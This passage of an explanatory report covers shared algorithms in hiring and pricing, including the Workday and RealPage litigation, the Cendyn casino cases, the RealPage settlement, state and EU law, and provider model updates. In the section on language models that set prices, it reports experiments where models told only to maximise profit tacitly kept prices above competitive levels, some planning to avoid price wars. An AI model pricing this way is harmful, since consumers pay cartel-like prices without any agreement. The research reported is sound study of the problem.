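The ensemble reply shows that a shared tool need not lose information if it contains all the information in the separate tools, but it is much less clear that anyone would build one. Hedden and Raghavan concede that to reproduce every hiring manager's judgement, a vendor would have to ask them all, which would defeat the purpose of the algorithm. They expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm gains an advantage by finding good people whom everyone else overlooks.

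### Why lending may be different

The counting argument is weaker for loans. An employer with one vacancy hires one person, however many good applicants there are, but a lender with enough money can approve everyone who meets its standard. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if firms took everyone above a fixed score, independent algorithms would accept more people. They dismiss this for hiring because it would require more jobs, but lenders could more plausibly make more loans. If the ten lenders in the earlier example had money to spare and all wrongly rejected the same good applicants, those rejections would not free up loans for anyone else.

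Hedden and Raghavan nevertheless expect lending to resemble hiring, because lenders have limited funds and borrowers can take on only so much debt. This is more convincing when credit is scarce. Independent decisions also give people who won't repay more chances to get a loan. If each of ten lenders approves 10% of these people, one who applies to all ten has a 65% chance of at least one approval. Lenders might respond by raising interest rates or tightening their standards, and some applicants who would repay would then lose out again. How many depends on how lenders react, which these models do not cover.

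### Mobley v. Workday

A California lawsuit is testing whether discrimination law can hold a common vendor responsible, meaning one whose software advises or decides for several competing firms. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none. He complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2021 and sued Workday in February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He alleges that Workday's AI discriminates by race, age and disability.

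Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegate part of that job, including rejecting applicants, to Workday's tools. She also said that Workday would not be liable as an employer's agent if its software, like a spreadsheet, only applied criteria the employer had chosen. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) repeats this limit.

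The 2025 order allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim together. The claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday objected that employers use its features differently. Lin treated the AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" at this stage, and held that statistics could prove its net effect even if some employers' results showed no discrimination. This approach would let applicants rely on a pattern across many employers that a check of one employer might miss.

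The order's immediate effect was to let Mobley notify other applicants. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated, and it applied what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar". The potential scale is very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period in question.

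Even a victory for the applicants would address only part of Creel and Hellman's concern. Disparate-impact law protects groups such as older workers. If a quirk in an algorithm excluded the same people everywhere, but they were of all ages, races and states of health, they would have no disparate-impact claim.

Lin has since allowed more of the case to proceed. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicants and jobs are outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July she denied Workday an immediate appeal of a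 ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. But a judge ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the applicants will not see it.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the applicants' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday mainly argues, in effect, that there is no monoculture. It says two companies built the three disputed features on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

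Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Workday adds in its filings that the plaintiffs' expert had no age data to analyse and gave no opinion on causation.

These are one side's arguments, but the plaintiffs do still have to prove that the software itself, rather than the separate choices of hundreds of employers, produced a disparity. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members will have to pursue their age claims individually.

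## How a shared pricing vendor can raise prices

A shared pricing tool can affect what every customer pays. Suppose two competing sellers have no costs, and each sells q = 100 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. A seller that raises its price by 1 loses two customers. One goes to the rival and the other buys nothing.

A seller that sets its own price p, taking its rival's price r as given, earns p(100 − 2p + r), which is highest at p = (100 + r)/4. If both sellers follow this rule, they each charge about 33.3. If both charge the same price, each earns p(100 − p), so a vendor that advises both and maximises their combined profit would recommend 50.

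| | Price of A | Price of B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 33.3 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| Both follow the vendor | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| A undercuts B | 37.5 | 50 | 2,813 | 1,875 |

A seller that raises its price from 33.3 to 34.3 loses 2 in profit, but its rival gains 33.3 from the customer who switches. A vendor maximising joint profit counts that gain, which a seller deciding alone would ignore. However, a seller whose rival charges 50 earns the most by charging 37.5, so a vendor that wants to keep prices at 50 has to discourage cuts.

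### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. The amended complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of the company's two main pricing products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management. The complaint presents the government's allegations, and RealPage called the original lawsuit "baseless", according to Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*.

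Every night, the software collected data from competing landlords on individual leases, including the rent after discounts and the length of the lease, and on how many people had visited a building or applied to live there. Public listings show asking rents for vacant apartments, but not what tenants agreed to pay or the terms of renewals. RealPage also took data from landlords who used its other products but set their own rents. These data agreements covered more than 16 million apartments.

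For each group of similar apartments in a building, the software chose a set of peer buildings and worked out the range of their rents. It forecast how many leases the landlord would sign and compared the forecast with a target. It then used leases from the building and its peers to estimate how many tenants the landlord would gain or lose at each rent, and recommended a new rent every day. The software recommended an increase if rents in the peer buildings had risen, even when the landlord's building was on target.

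Several features made increases more likely than cuts. For example, the software could recommend a rent above the top of the peer range but never one below the bottom. In the two-seller example, if both sellers charge 50, the bottom of the range is 50, so software with this limit could not recommend the profitable cut to 37.5.

If the software predicted too little demand to fill a building, it lowered the target number of leases instead of cutting the rent. When a group of apartments reached its target, the software recommended the highest rent among the peers, even if some apartments were empty. Another feature, the "governor", allowed increases that would raise revenue, but recommended a recent average rent when the calculation called for a cut.

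RealPage also told landlords to stop offering concessions, such as a month of free rent. The share of apartments with concessions fell from about 30% in 2013 to under 15% in 2023, although a stronger rental market could explain some of the fall.

Landlords could reject a recommendation, but that took more work than accepting it. A property manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to give a business reason for each rejection. A RealPage adviser could also take a disagreement to the manager's supervisor. Between 2017 and mid-2023, landlords set 40–50% of rents for new leases within 1% of the recommendation and more than 85% within 5%. The second figure probably overstates the software's influence, because many landlords would have chosen a rent within 5% of the recommendation anyway. RealPage agreed to change many of these features in a November 2025 settlement, according to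 the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025).

### Pooled data, joint profit and separate algorithms

A shared vendor can affect prices by pooling its clients' private data or by maximising their joint profit. Algorithms from separate vendors may also learn to charge high prices, even when the sellers have no link to each other.

Pooled data let a seller respond to its rivals' circumstances. A seller that knows its rival has strong demand can expect the rival to charge more, so it can charge more too. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, find that sharing such data makes prices more sensitive to each seller's demand and more correlated across sellers, especially if the sellers use a common vendor. This pushes prices down as well as up, so it doesn't necessarily raise the average price.

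Data can also mislead an algorithm. If the two sellers in the example have always changed their prices together, their past sales data will show a loss of one customer per unit of price increase instead of two, because the rival was never cheaper. A seller that mistakes this for the effect of its own price will charge 50, although nobody intended to coordinate. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies how algorithms with a faulty model of demand can set prices above the competitive level in this way, without a common vendor.

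To maximize its clients' joint profit, a vendor has to calculate how customers respond when all the clients raise their prices, not just one. In the two-seller example, that calculation leads to a price of 50, while calculating the response to one seller's increase leads to 33.3. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that outsiders do not know which of the two calculations RealPage used for rents.

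A vendor may not want to maximise its clients' joint profit, because it has to persuade each of them to buy the software. If the rival charges 50, a seller earns 2,500 by following the vendor's advice and 2,813 by ignoring it, so high recommended prices also benefit sellers who do not buy the software. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, Harrington (2022) models a vendor that designs its algorithm to maximise its own profit, knowing that firms will adopt it only if doing so raises theirs. He finds that outsourcing does not reduce competition but makes prices more sensitive to demand. Consumers are worse off and industry profit rises, and the effect is larger when the products are closer substitutes.

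The two-seller example shows how prices that respond to demand can cost customers more even if the sellers compete. Suppose the 100 in the demand formula is 60 half the time and 140 the other half. Sellers that do not notice the change keep charging 33.3. Sellers that notice it charge 20 when demand is weak and 46.7 when it is strong, which still averages 33.3 over time. But they sell more than twice as many units at the high price, so the average customer pays 38.7.

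Harrington's description of this effect has varied. In an earlier draft, *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (2020), he called it "anticompetitive" even when only one firm adopts the algorithm, and found that it grows with the number of adopters. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, he argues that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level even without its clients' knowledge. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest one such incentive, which is that coordinated prices rise as more landlords join, helping the vendor show existing clients that the software is worth keeping.

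### Better forecasting or coordination?

Calder-Wang and Kim tried to separate the two explanations using annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 US metropolitan areas. By 2019 their data covered 37,216 buildings. They drew on conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used which pricing software, and when.

They first compared users and non-users among buildings of similar quality in the same area. Users charged less and filled more apartments during the 2008–2010 recession, but charged more and had more vacancies in the recovery, from about 2014. The lower rents are strong evidence that the software helped landlords react to demand, but they do not rule out coordination. If the 100 in the two-seller example falls to 60, sellers that coordinate charge 30, which is less than the old competitive price of 33.3 but more than the new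 one of 20.

Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. As more buildings adopt the software, its users' rents and occupancy should move in the same direction if it only helps landlords react faster. If it coordinates them, rents should rise and occupancy should fall. They found the second pattern where more buildings used the same software, but no significant effect from buildings that used the competing product. Costs that happened to rise in the same neighbourhoods could also produce this pattern.

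To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated tenants' demand in ten cities. A 1% rent increase at a typical building would lose it about 3.3% of its tenants, but the same increase at every apartment building in the data would lose them only 1.3%, because tenants would have fewer cheaper places to go. They used these estimates to calculate how far rents would exceed costs in two cases, one where each landlord maximised its own profit and one where all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Given actual rents, each case implies different costs. They then tested which set of implied costs was less related to factors that should affect competition but not costs, such as how closely a building resembles its rivals.

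For 2009–2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of YieldStar and, separately, among users of Lease Rent Options (LRO), a competing product until RealPage bought it in December 2017. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For 2018–2019, it could not distinguish full coordination among all RealPage's customers from competition.

The LRO result matters because LRO got its data differently. According to the Justice Department, its users mostly entered information about competitors by hand, taking some from public websites and some from the competitors directly. If the test is right about LRO, the nightly pooling of lease data cannot be the whole explanation, and banning it might not end the effect. But the test cannot show how coordination arose. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms, and they use "coordination" only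 to mean that prices are better explained by users maximizing their joint profit than by each maximizing its own.

The paper estimates the effect of coordination at about $25 per apartment per month in 2019. Across the 4.2 million apartments that used the software, that is about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. The monthly figure would have been $53 if RealPage had fully coordinated the users of both products. A PYMNTS article drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol explains why the effect may be fairly small. When nearby buildings are almost full, they have little room for tenants who leave after a rent increase, so landlords gain less from coordinating.

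The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also estimated the harm from coordination, but it is not independent evidence. Its appendix, by the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA, 2024), takes estimates of tenants' demand from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper.

The usual measure of market concentration is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares, and the Justice Department calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The figure for building ownership in the ten cities was below 80, so a regulator that looked only at ownership would have seen little cause for concern. But the figure for pricing software approached 3,000 in Seattle.

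The main evidence from another industry is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. They inferred when stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Calder-Wang and Kim report that prices rose after adoption in local markets with two competing stations, but not where a station had no local competitor. Better forecasting alone does not easily explain this difference, because it should also have helped stations without competitors. Margins rose only after both competitors had adopted the software, according to Lee (2026) in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. The German study did not identify which software each station used, so it cannot distinguish the effect of a shared vendor from that of separate algorithms.

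### Language models that set prices

Experiments have produced high prices without any common vendor. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had pairs of simple learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms settled above the competitive price. When one undercut the other, its rival also cut its price for a while before both returned to the high price. Fish and colleagues later put language models in the same market and told them only to maximise long-run profit. According to Lee's summary, the models soon charged more than the competitive price without communicating, and their written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices rose.

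Other algorithms usually compete on price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where two firms sell the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices.

Language models kept prices high when they set a new price every round and could read the recent history of both firms' prices, but moved towards competitive prices when they updated their strategy only every 25 or 50 rounds from a summary of past results. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and its instructions could miss what determines the price.

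Lee tested whether high prices depend on competitors using the same model. Four firms used low-cost models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek to set prices for 200 rounds, and Lee ran each combination 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the price that maximised joint profit was 2.05. The table shows how much of the possible gain from coordination the firms captured on average, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the maximum joint profit.

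| Models used by the four firms | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% |
| One of each | 2% |

GPT's prices averaged 2.62, so high that the firms lost too many customers to profit from the high prices. Its negative figure therefore does not mean that customers got a good deal.

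Across all combinations, mixed-model markets captured 31% of the possible gain and single-model markets captured 40%, but the difference could be due to chance. None of the effects of particular mixtures remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. The experiment used the companies' cheapest models with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might behave differently.

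Mixing models did affect which firms profited. Gemini started at the highest price and helped keep prices up, but in mixed markets firms using it earned less than firms using Claude or DeepSeek, which drew away some customers by charging slightly less.

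## When a shared pricing algorithm breaks antitrust law

US antitrust law does not ban high prices. If the two sellers in the earlier example each decide separately to charge 50, their customers have no claim, even though they pay as much as they would to a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law that US courts use against cartels, applies only to a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, so whoever brings the case has to show that the sellers agreed.

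### What counts as an agreement

Competitors who fix prices rarely leave a written record, so courts allow plaintiffs to infer an agreement from how the firms behave. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel software, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that parallel pricing is not enough, because a hotel that can see its rivals' rates may keep its own rate high if it expects them to match any cut. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or signs that the firms gave one another assurances. The first two count for less in a market with few sellers, who tend to watch and follow one another even without an agreement.

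The agreement must also restrain trade unreasonably. Courts usually decide this under the "rule of reason", by studying the market and weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing among competitors, are illegal "per se", without any such weighing. Under the rule of reason, RealPage could cite the lower rents that Calder-Wang and Kim found among users of pricing software during the recession, but this would be no defence under the per se rule.

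Antitrust lawyers compare a common vendor and its clients to a wheel, in which the vendor is the hub, the clients are the spokes, and an agreement among the clients is the rim. Each client's contract with the vendor is easy to prove but usually lawful. To win a per se case, plaintiffs have to prove the rim. Clients of a software company may never communicate with one another, so a court has to decide whether they agreed with one another by using the same product while knowing that their competitors did too.

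The federal case against RealPage relied on two other kinds of agreement, which the Department of Justice summarised in a July 2026 filing about the landlord Willow Bridge. It alleged that landlords unlawfully shared private data through RealPage, and that each landlord agreed with RealPage to align its prices, understanding that using the software would likely have this effect. The second theory depends on each landlord's agreement with the vendor, so it does not require a rim, meaning an agreement among the landlords themselves. The Department also alleged that RealPage and the participating landlords together had enough market power to harm renters, which is the kind of fact courts look for under the rule of reason.

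### The renters' case against RealPage

Renters across the country brought their own claims, which a federal court in Tennessee combined into one class action. In December 2023 Judge Waverly Crenshaw let the main claims proceed. He found an agreement among the landlords plausible, mainly because the renters alleged that each landlord had given RealPage its private data knowing that its competitors would do the same and that RealPage would use all of it to recommend rents. But he applied the rule of reason rather than the per se rule, partly because the landlords had not given up all control over their pricing. A year later a federal judge in Seattle applied the per se rule to similar claims against Yardi, a competitor of RealPage.

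The renters' case ended in settlements, so no jury will decide whether the landlords conspired. The first 26 settlements were worth $141.8 million, according to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). The landlords who signed them also agreed to stop giving RealPage private data for use in competitors' recommendations. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court had approved payments of nearly $360 million by November 2026. At the 2019 rate implied by Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates, the cost to renters would exceed that total within four months.

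### One vendor in two casino cities

Cendyn sells Rainmaker, software that recommends room rates to casino-hotels. Hotel guests sued Cendyn and its clients in Las Vegas and again in Atlantic City. The complaints were largely similar, but the two cases have had different outcomes so far.

In the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a Nevada judge dismissed the claims in May 2024, mainly because the guests had not plausibly alleged that confidential information passed from one hotel to another through the algorithm. On appeal, the guests dropped the hub-and-spoke claim and argued that the hotels' licences with Cendyn themselves restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in August 2025, treating the licences as ordinary software purchases that left each hotel free to set its own prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April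 2026.

A New Jersey judge had dismissed the Atlantic City case for much the same reasons as the Nevada judge, but the Third Circuit reversed that decision on 29 July 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

The two courts that considered the Atlantic City complaint disagreed about whether it alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. The guests had written that Rainmaker processes each hotel's private data "along with" similar data from competing hotels. The trial judge did not read this as an allegation of pooling, but the appeals court did (Holland & Knight, 2026). The appeals judges added that nobody could expect the guests to explain how secret software works before seeing any evidence from the company.

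Several other allegations helped the guests' case. Each hotel allegedly knew that its competitors were supplying the same kind of data and receiving recommendations based on all of it. The hotels accepted 90% of the recommended rates. Cendyn reserved overrides for "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it used them. A former Cendyn executive had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" on price.

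The guests also cited state figures on prices and occupancy. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more. This is odd for a casino-hotel, because empty rooms also mean fewer gamblers. In 2017 gambling brought in about 72% of the industry's revenue in the city, and rooms only 11%. The court said it could think of "no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping their rates up.

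Rising costs can also produce the same pattern without any coordination, but the guests did not have to rule out that explanation yet. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and asks only whether they make an agreement plausible.

The hotels also pointed out that they had signed up for Rainmaker at various times between 2004 and 2018, which suggested they had not coordinated. The court replied that the relevant conduct was their continued use of the software from 2018, by which time they all had it. The hotels further argued that they kept the final say over their rates. But an agreement to fix prices is illegal even if the parties sometimes depart from it, and the judges said only that the claim might fail if the hotels had done so routinely.

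The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas would now be conspirators. The judges took the warning seriously but distinguished spreadsheets, which do not collect private data from each station and turn it into prices for all of them. They also stressed that they had not decided how Rainmaker works, and that the guests will face a higher burden at the next stage.

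The lawyers Goerlich, Powell and colleagues think the conflict between the two appeals courts could lead to Supreme Court review (*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, 2026). But the conflict is narrower than the outcomes suggest, because the courts ruled on different issues. The Ninth Circuit ruled on the licences, while the Third Circuit, in the Atlantic City case, was the first appeals court to directly address what plaintiffs must allege about a hub-and-spoke conspiracy of this kind (Paul Weiss, *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*).

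In both the rental and the casino cases, a lot depended on whether the plaintiffs could plausibly allege that the vendor pooled private data. The obvious first step for a vendor that wants to reduce its legal risk is therefore to stop pooling. It is less certain that prices would then fall, because there are signs of coordination among users of LRO, which did not rely on such pooling.

### What RealPage agreed to change

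RealPage and the federal government settled on 24 November 2025. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the terms, which include separate rules for recommending rents and for training the software's models.

When the software recommends a rent, it may not use private data from buildings with other owners. It can still use the landlord's own data and anything the public can easily find, such as advertised rents. However, if a building has little history and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building outside the metropolitan area until the first building has two years of records.

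RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in effect. Most leases last a year, so the first condition excludes most current rents, and the second excludes the rest. Three existing models may learn how demand differs between states, but not between cities or neighbourhoods. Other models trained on such data must not distinguish places within the country. RealPage may train only one model on private rent data, which predicts whether tenants will renew after they receive an offer.

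The settlement also changes many of the features that made increases more likely than cuts.

| Feature | As the government described it | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Range of peer rents | Recommendations could go above the top but not below the bottom | Landlords can let recommendations go as far below the range as above it |
| Governor | Favoured increases over cuts | Equal limits on increases and cuts, which the landlord sets |
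| Target number of leases | Software lowered it when demand looked too weak | No reductions, except for rounding |
| Apartments that reach their target | Software recommended the highest peer rent | Software uses only the building's own information |
| Rejecting a recommendation | Took more work than accepting it | RealPage may not discourage or impede it |

A court-appointed monitor can inspect the software's code and training records, and sends the Justice Department a yearly report that is generally confidential. The monitor serves for three years, which the Department can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, but the Department can end it after four. During the first five years, the Department can ask the court for further measures if it decides that the terms have not fully repaired the harm. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune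 (2025).

The judge's approval of the RealPage settlement in May 2026 was almost certainly final, although MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) has "final" in its headline and "preliminary" in its summary. Preliminary approval is a step in class-action settlements. In a federal antitrust settlement, the public comments first, and the court can then enter the final judgment if it finds the judgment is in the public interest, as the Justice Department explained when it announced the deal. The comment stage was over by 8 May, when the government published the department's *Response to Public Comments* (2026).

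The Charlotte station WSOC-TV then reported that the judge had approved a final judgment of nearly 40 pages, and Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc* lists his approval on 19 May. In July the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge defined the RealPage judgment as "entered" in the case, but another clause covers what happens "after entry", which could be left over from an earlier draft. If the judge did enter the judgment in May 2026, it will run until May 2033.

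### Why the settlement may change little

The law firm Taft told landlords they could "shrug this off". In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, it called the federal case "much ado about nothing" and noted that RealPage said its products already included many of the required changes.

The most detailed criticism of the settlement is in the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that supported the guests in both Cendyn appeals, thinks the settlement has the right aims but leaves gaps in the rules on data. Landlords may still enter whatever they know about their competitors, and the software may use it to recommend a rent. In a city with a few large landlords, one of them could collect the others' plans and enter them all. The settlement forbids RealPage from using such data in training,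 although the institute says it allows this. It also forbids RealPage from sharing what one landlord enters with another.

The institute also found an ambiguity in the ban on live data, which covers buildings whose owner differs from that of "a Subject Property", meaning a building that gets recommendations from the software. If this means the one building whose rent the software is calculating, no competitor's private data can go into the calculation. If it means every building that uses the software, RealPage could go on pooling all its customers' data and would lose only data from non-customers. The institute considers the first reading more likely. The settlement also requires the court to interpret its terms in favour of competition, which should make the second reading hard to defend. After considering the institute's public comment and seven others, the Justice Department stood by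 the settlement.

A vendor may not need private data to raise prices, which is a harder problem. In a hypothetical from the American Antitrust Institute, RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20% rent increase to every landlord in a city, and each landlord guesses that the others have received similar advice and raises its rents by 10%. The two-seller example suggests that such an increase could last. If both sellers charge 10% more than the competitive price, each makes a profit of about 2,322 instead of 2,222. A seller that then undercuts its rival can raise its profit only to about 2,335, so it has little reason to start a price war.

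The settlement only partly addresses this. It bars RealPage from using the same artificial demand curve, one made up without real lease data, for competing owners in the same metropolitan area, and it makes recommendations easier for landlords to reject. But the terms do not clearly stop RealPage from recommending rents above the competitive level, and a landlord who rejects a recommendation may still use it as a starting point.

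Other companies may now treat RealPage's terms as the standard. The proposed settlement for Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, generally forbids it to use software trained on other owners' private data, but the Justice Department would let it use any product that meets RealPage's looser terms.

In July 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for their residents, because the private settlements bar them (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). States in the North Carolina case are also contesting RealPage's argument that the federal deal has left them with nothing to sue over (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The suits will take time, and a judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled a March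 2027 trial date in the city's own case (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

### Laws about the tool itself

Some states have passed laws that apply directly to shared pricing tools. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data, even public data, to recommend or influence a price.

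AB 325 restricts these algorithms without banning them. It forbids people to use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which adds little to the older law. It also forbids users and distributors from coercing others into adopting an algorithm's recommended price. This ban does not require an agreement among competitors, so it could reach a vendor that makes its recommendations very hard to refuse. The act does not define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether conduct like Cendyn's alleged scoring of overrides qualifies. AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case under California antitrust law, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

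New York's law is stricter but covers only housing. *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, by Albertson, Ensign and colleagues, reports that the law broadly prohibits rent-setting software that draws on data from several unconnected landlords, whether the data are public or private. A product that meets the federal terms could therefore still be illegal in New York if it uses competitors' advertised rents.

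RealPage sued New York's attorney general in November 2025, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting speech based on its content, viewpoint and speaker. When Patterson Belknap described the case in January 2026, it was still undecided, and written arguments on RealPage's request to block the law were due in February. If courts treat a price recommendation as protected speech, states will find it harder to ban a tool for what it recommends, in rental housing or other markets, and may have to go back to proving agreements.

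### The same facts under EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, even if they never settle on a plan. In the *Eturas* case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message about a 3% cap on online discounts and built the cap into the software. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting openly.

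Exchanging sensitive information can itself break Article 101, even without any agreement on rents. Landlords who knowingly sent current lease data to a common vendor for use in setting one another's rents would therefore find it hard to defend themselves in Europe. But EU law lets a firm watch its competitors and adapt to them independently.

In experiments, language models have reached high prices without communicating. Suppose two shops each ask Claude to set prices based on their competitors' public prices, and both end up charging more than the competitive level. The shops have not agreed on anything or exchanged private data, so neither section 1 of the Sherman Act nor Article 101 of the EU treaty would ordinarily apply. A California court might decide that Claude was a common pricing algorithm, but customers would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

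## Model updates that change every dependent product at once

If the two shops that use Claude to set prices both move to a newer version in the same week, their prices may change even though neither shop decided to change its pricing. A business that builds on a leading closed model has no copy of it. Its software sends each request through an interface called an API to the provider, which controls the model that produces the answer.

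### What can change beneath a product

A provider can replace a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without changing the model's name. OpenAI uses the name "chat-latest" to sell access to whichever model paying ChatGPT users currently get. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that this name began referring to a new model on 24 November 2026, and it recommends other models for products in regular use.

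Providers can also change how a model behaves without retraining it. They can rewrite the system instructions, a hidden text that the model receives before the user's message, and the change can take effect within hours. They can also adjust the safety filters, which block some requests, so a product that uses the model can lose or gain abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that many users found the filters on the company's Fable 5 model too broad.

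An update can also remove settings that developers use to control a model. One such setting is "temperature", which determines how random a model's answers are. A business that wanted consistent decisions would set it low. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature as removed from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, where requests that include it now return an error.

Providers also change their prices. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November 2026 at an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that providers bill for). The price doubled after 30 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A deployer may respond by switching to a cheaper model or reducing the amount of reasoning the model does, and either choice can alter the product's answers.

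### Pinned versions, moving names and retirement

A pinned version is a fixed release of a model that a customer keeps using until the provider retires it. A name such as "gemini-flash-latest" instead always points to the newest release. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" name, and advises most businesses to use a specific stable model, which "usually" doesn't change. Google's release notes show that "gemini-flash-latest" switched models in January 2026 and again in May.

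Pinning postpones a change but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only about two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The table shows some recent cases.

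| Model | Provider announced the change | Change takes effect | What happens to requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | They fail |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | They fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon answers |
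| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |

A failed request stops the product, which is bad for its users but hard for the deployer to miss. When Google answers with a different model, the product usually keeps working and the deployer may not notice the change. But a switch can still cause problems. The move from Gemini 2.5 Pro changed several technical requirements that could break existing software, and Google warned that Gemini 4 Carbon may be slower and more expensive than Argon on complex tasks.

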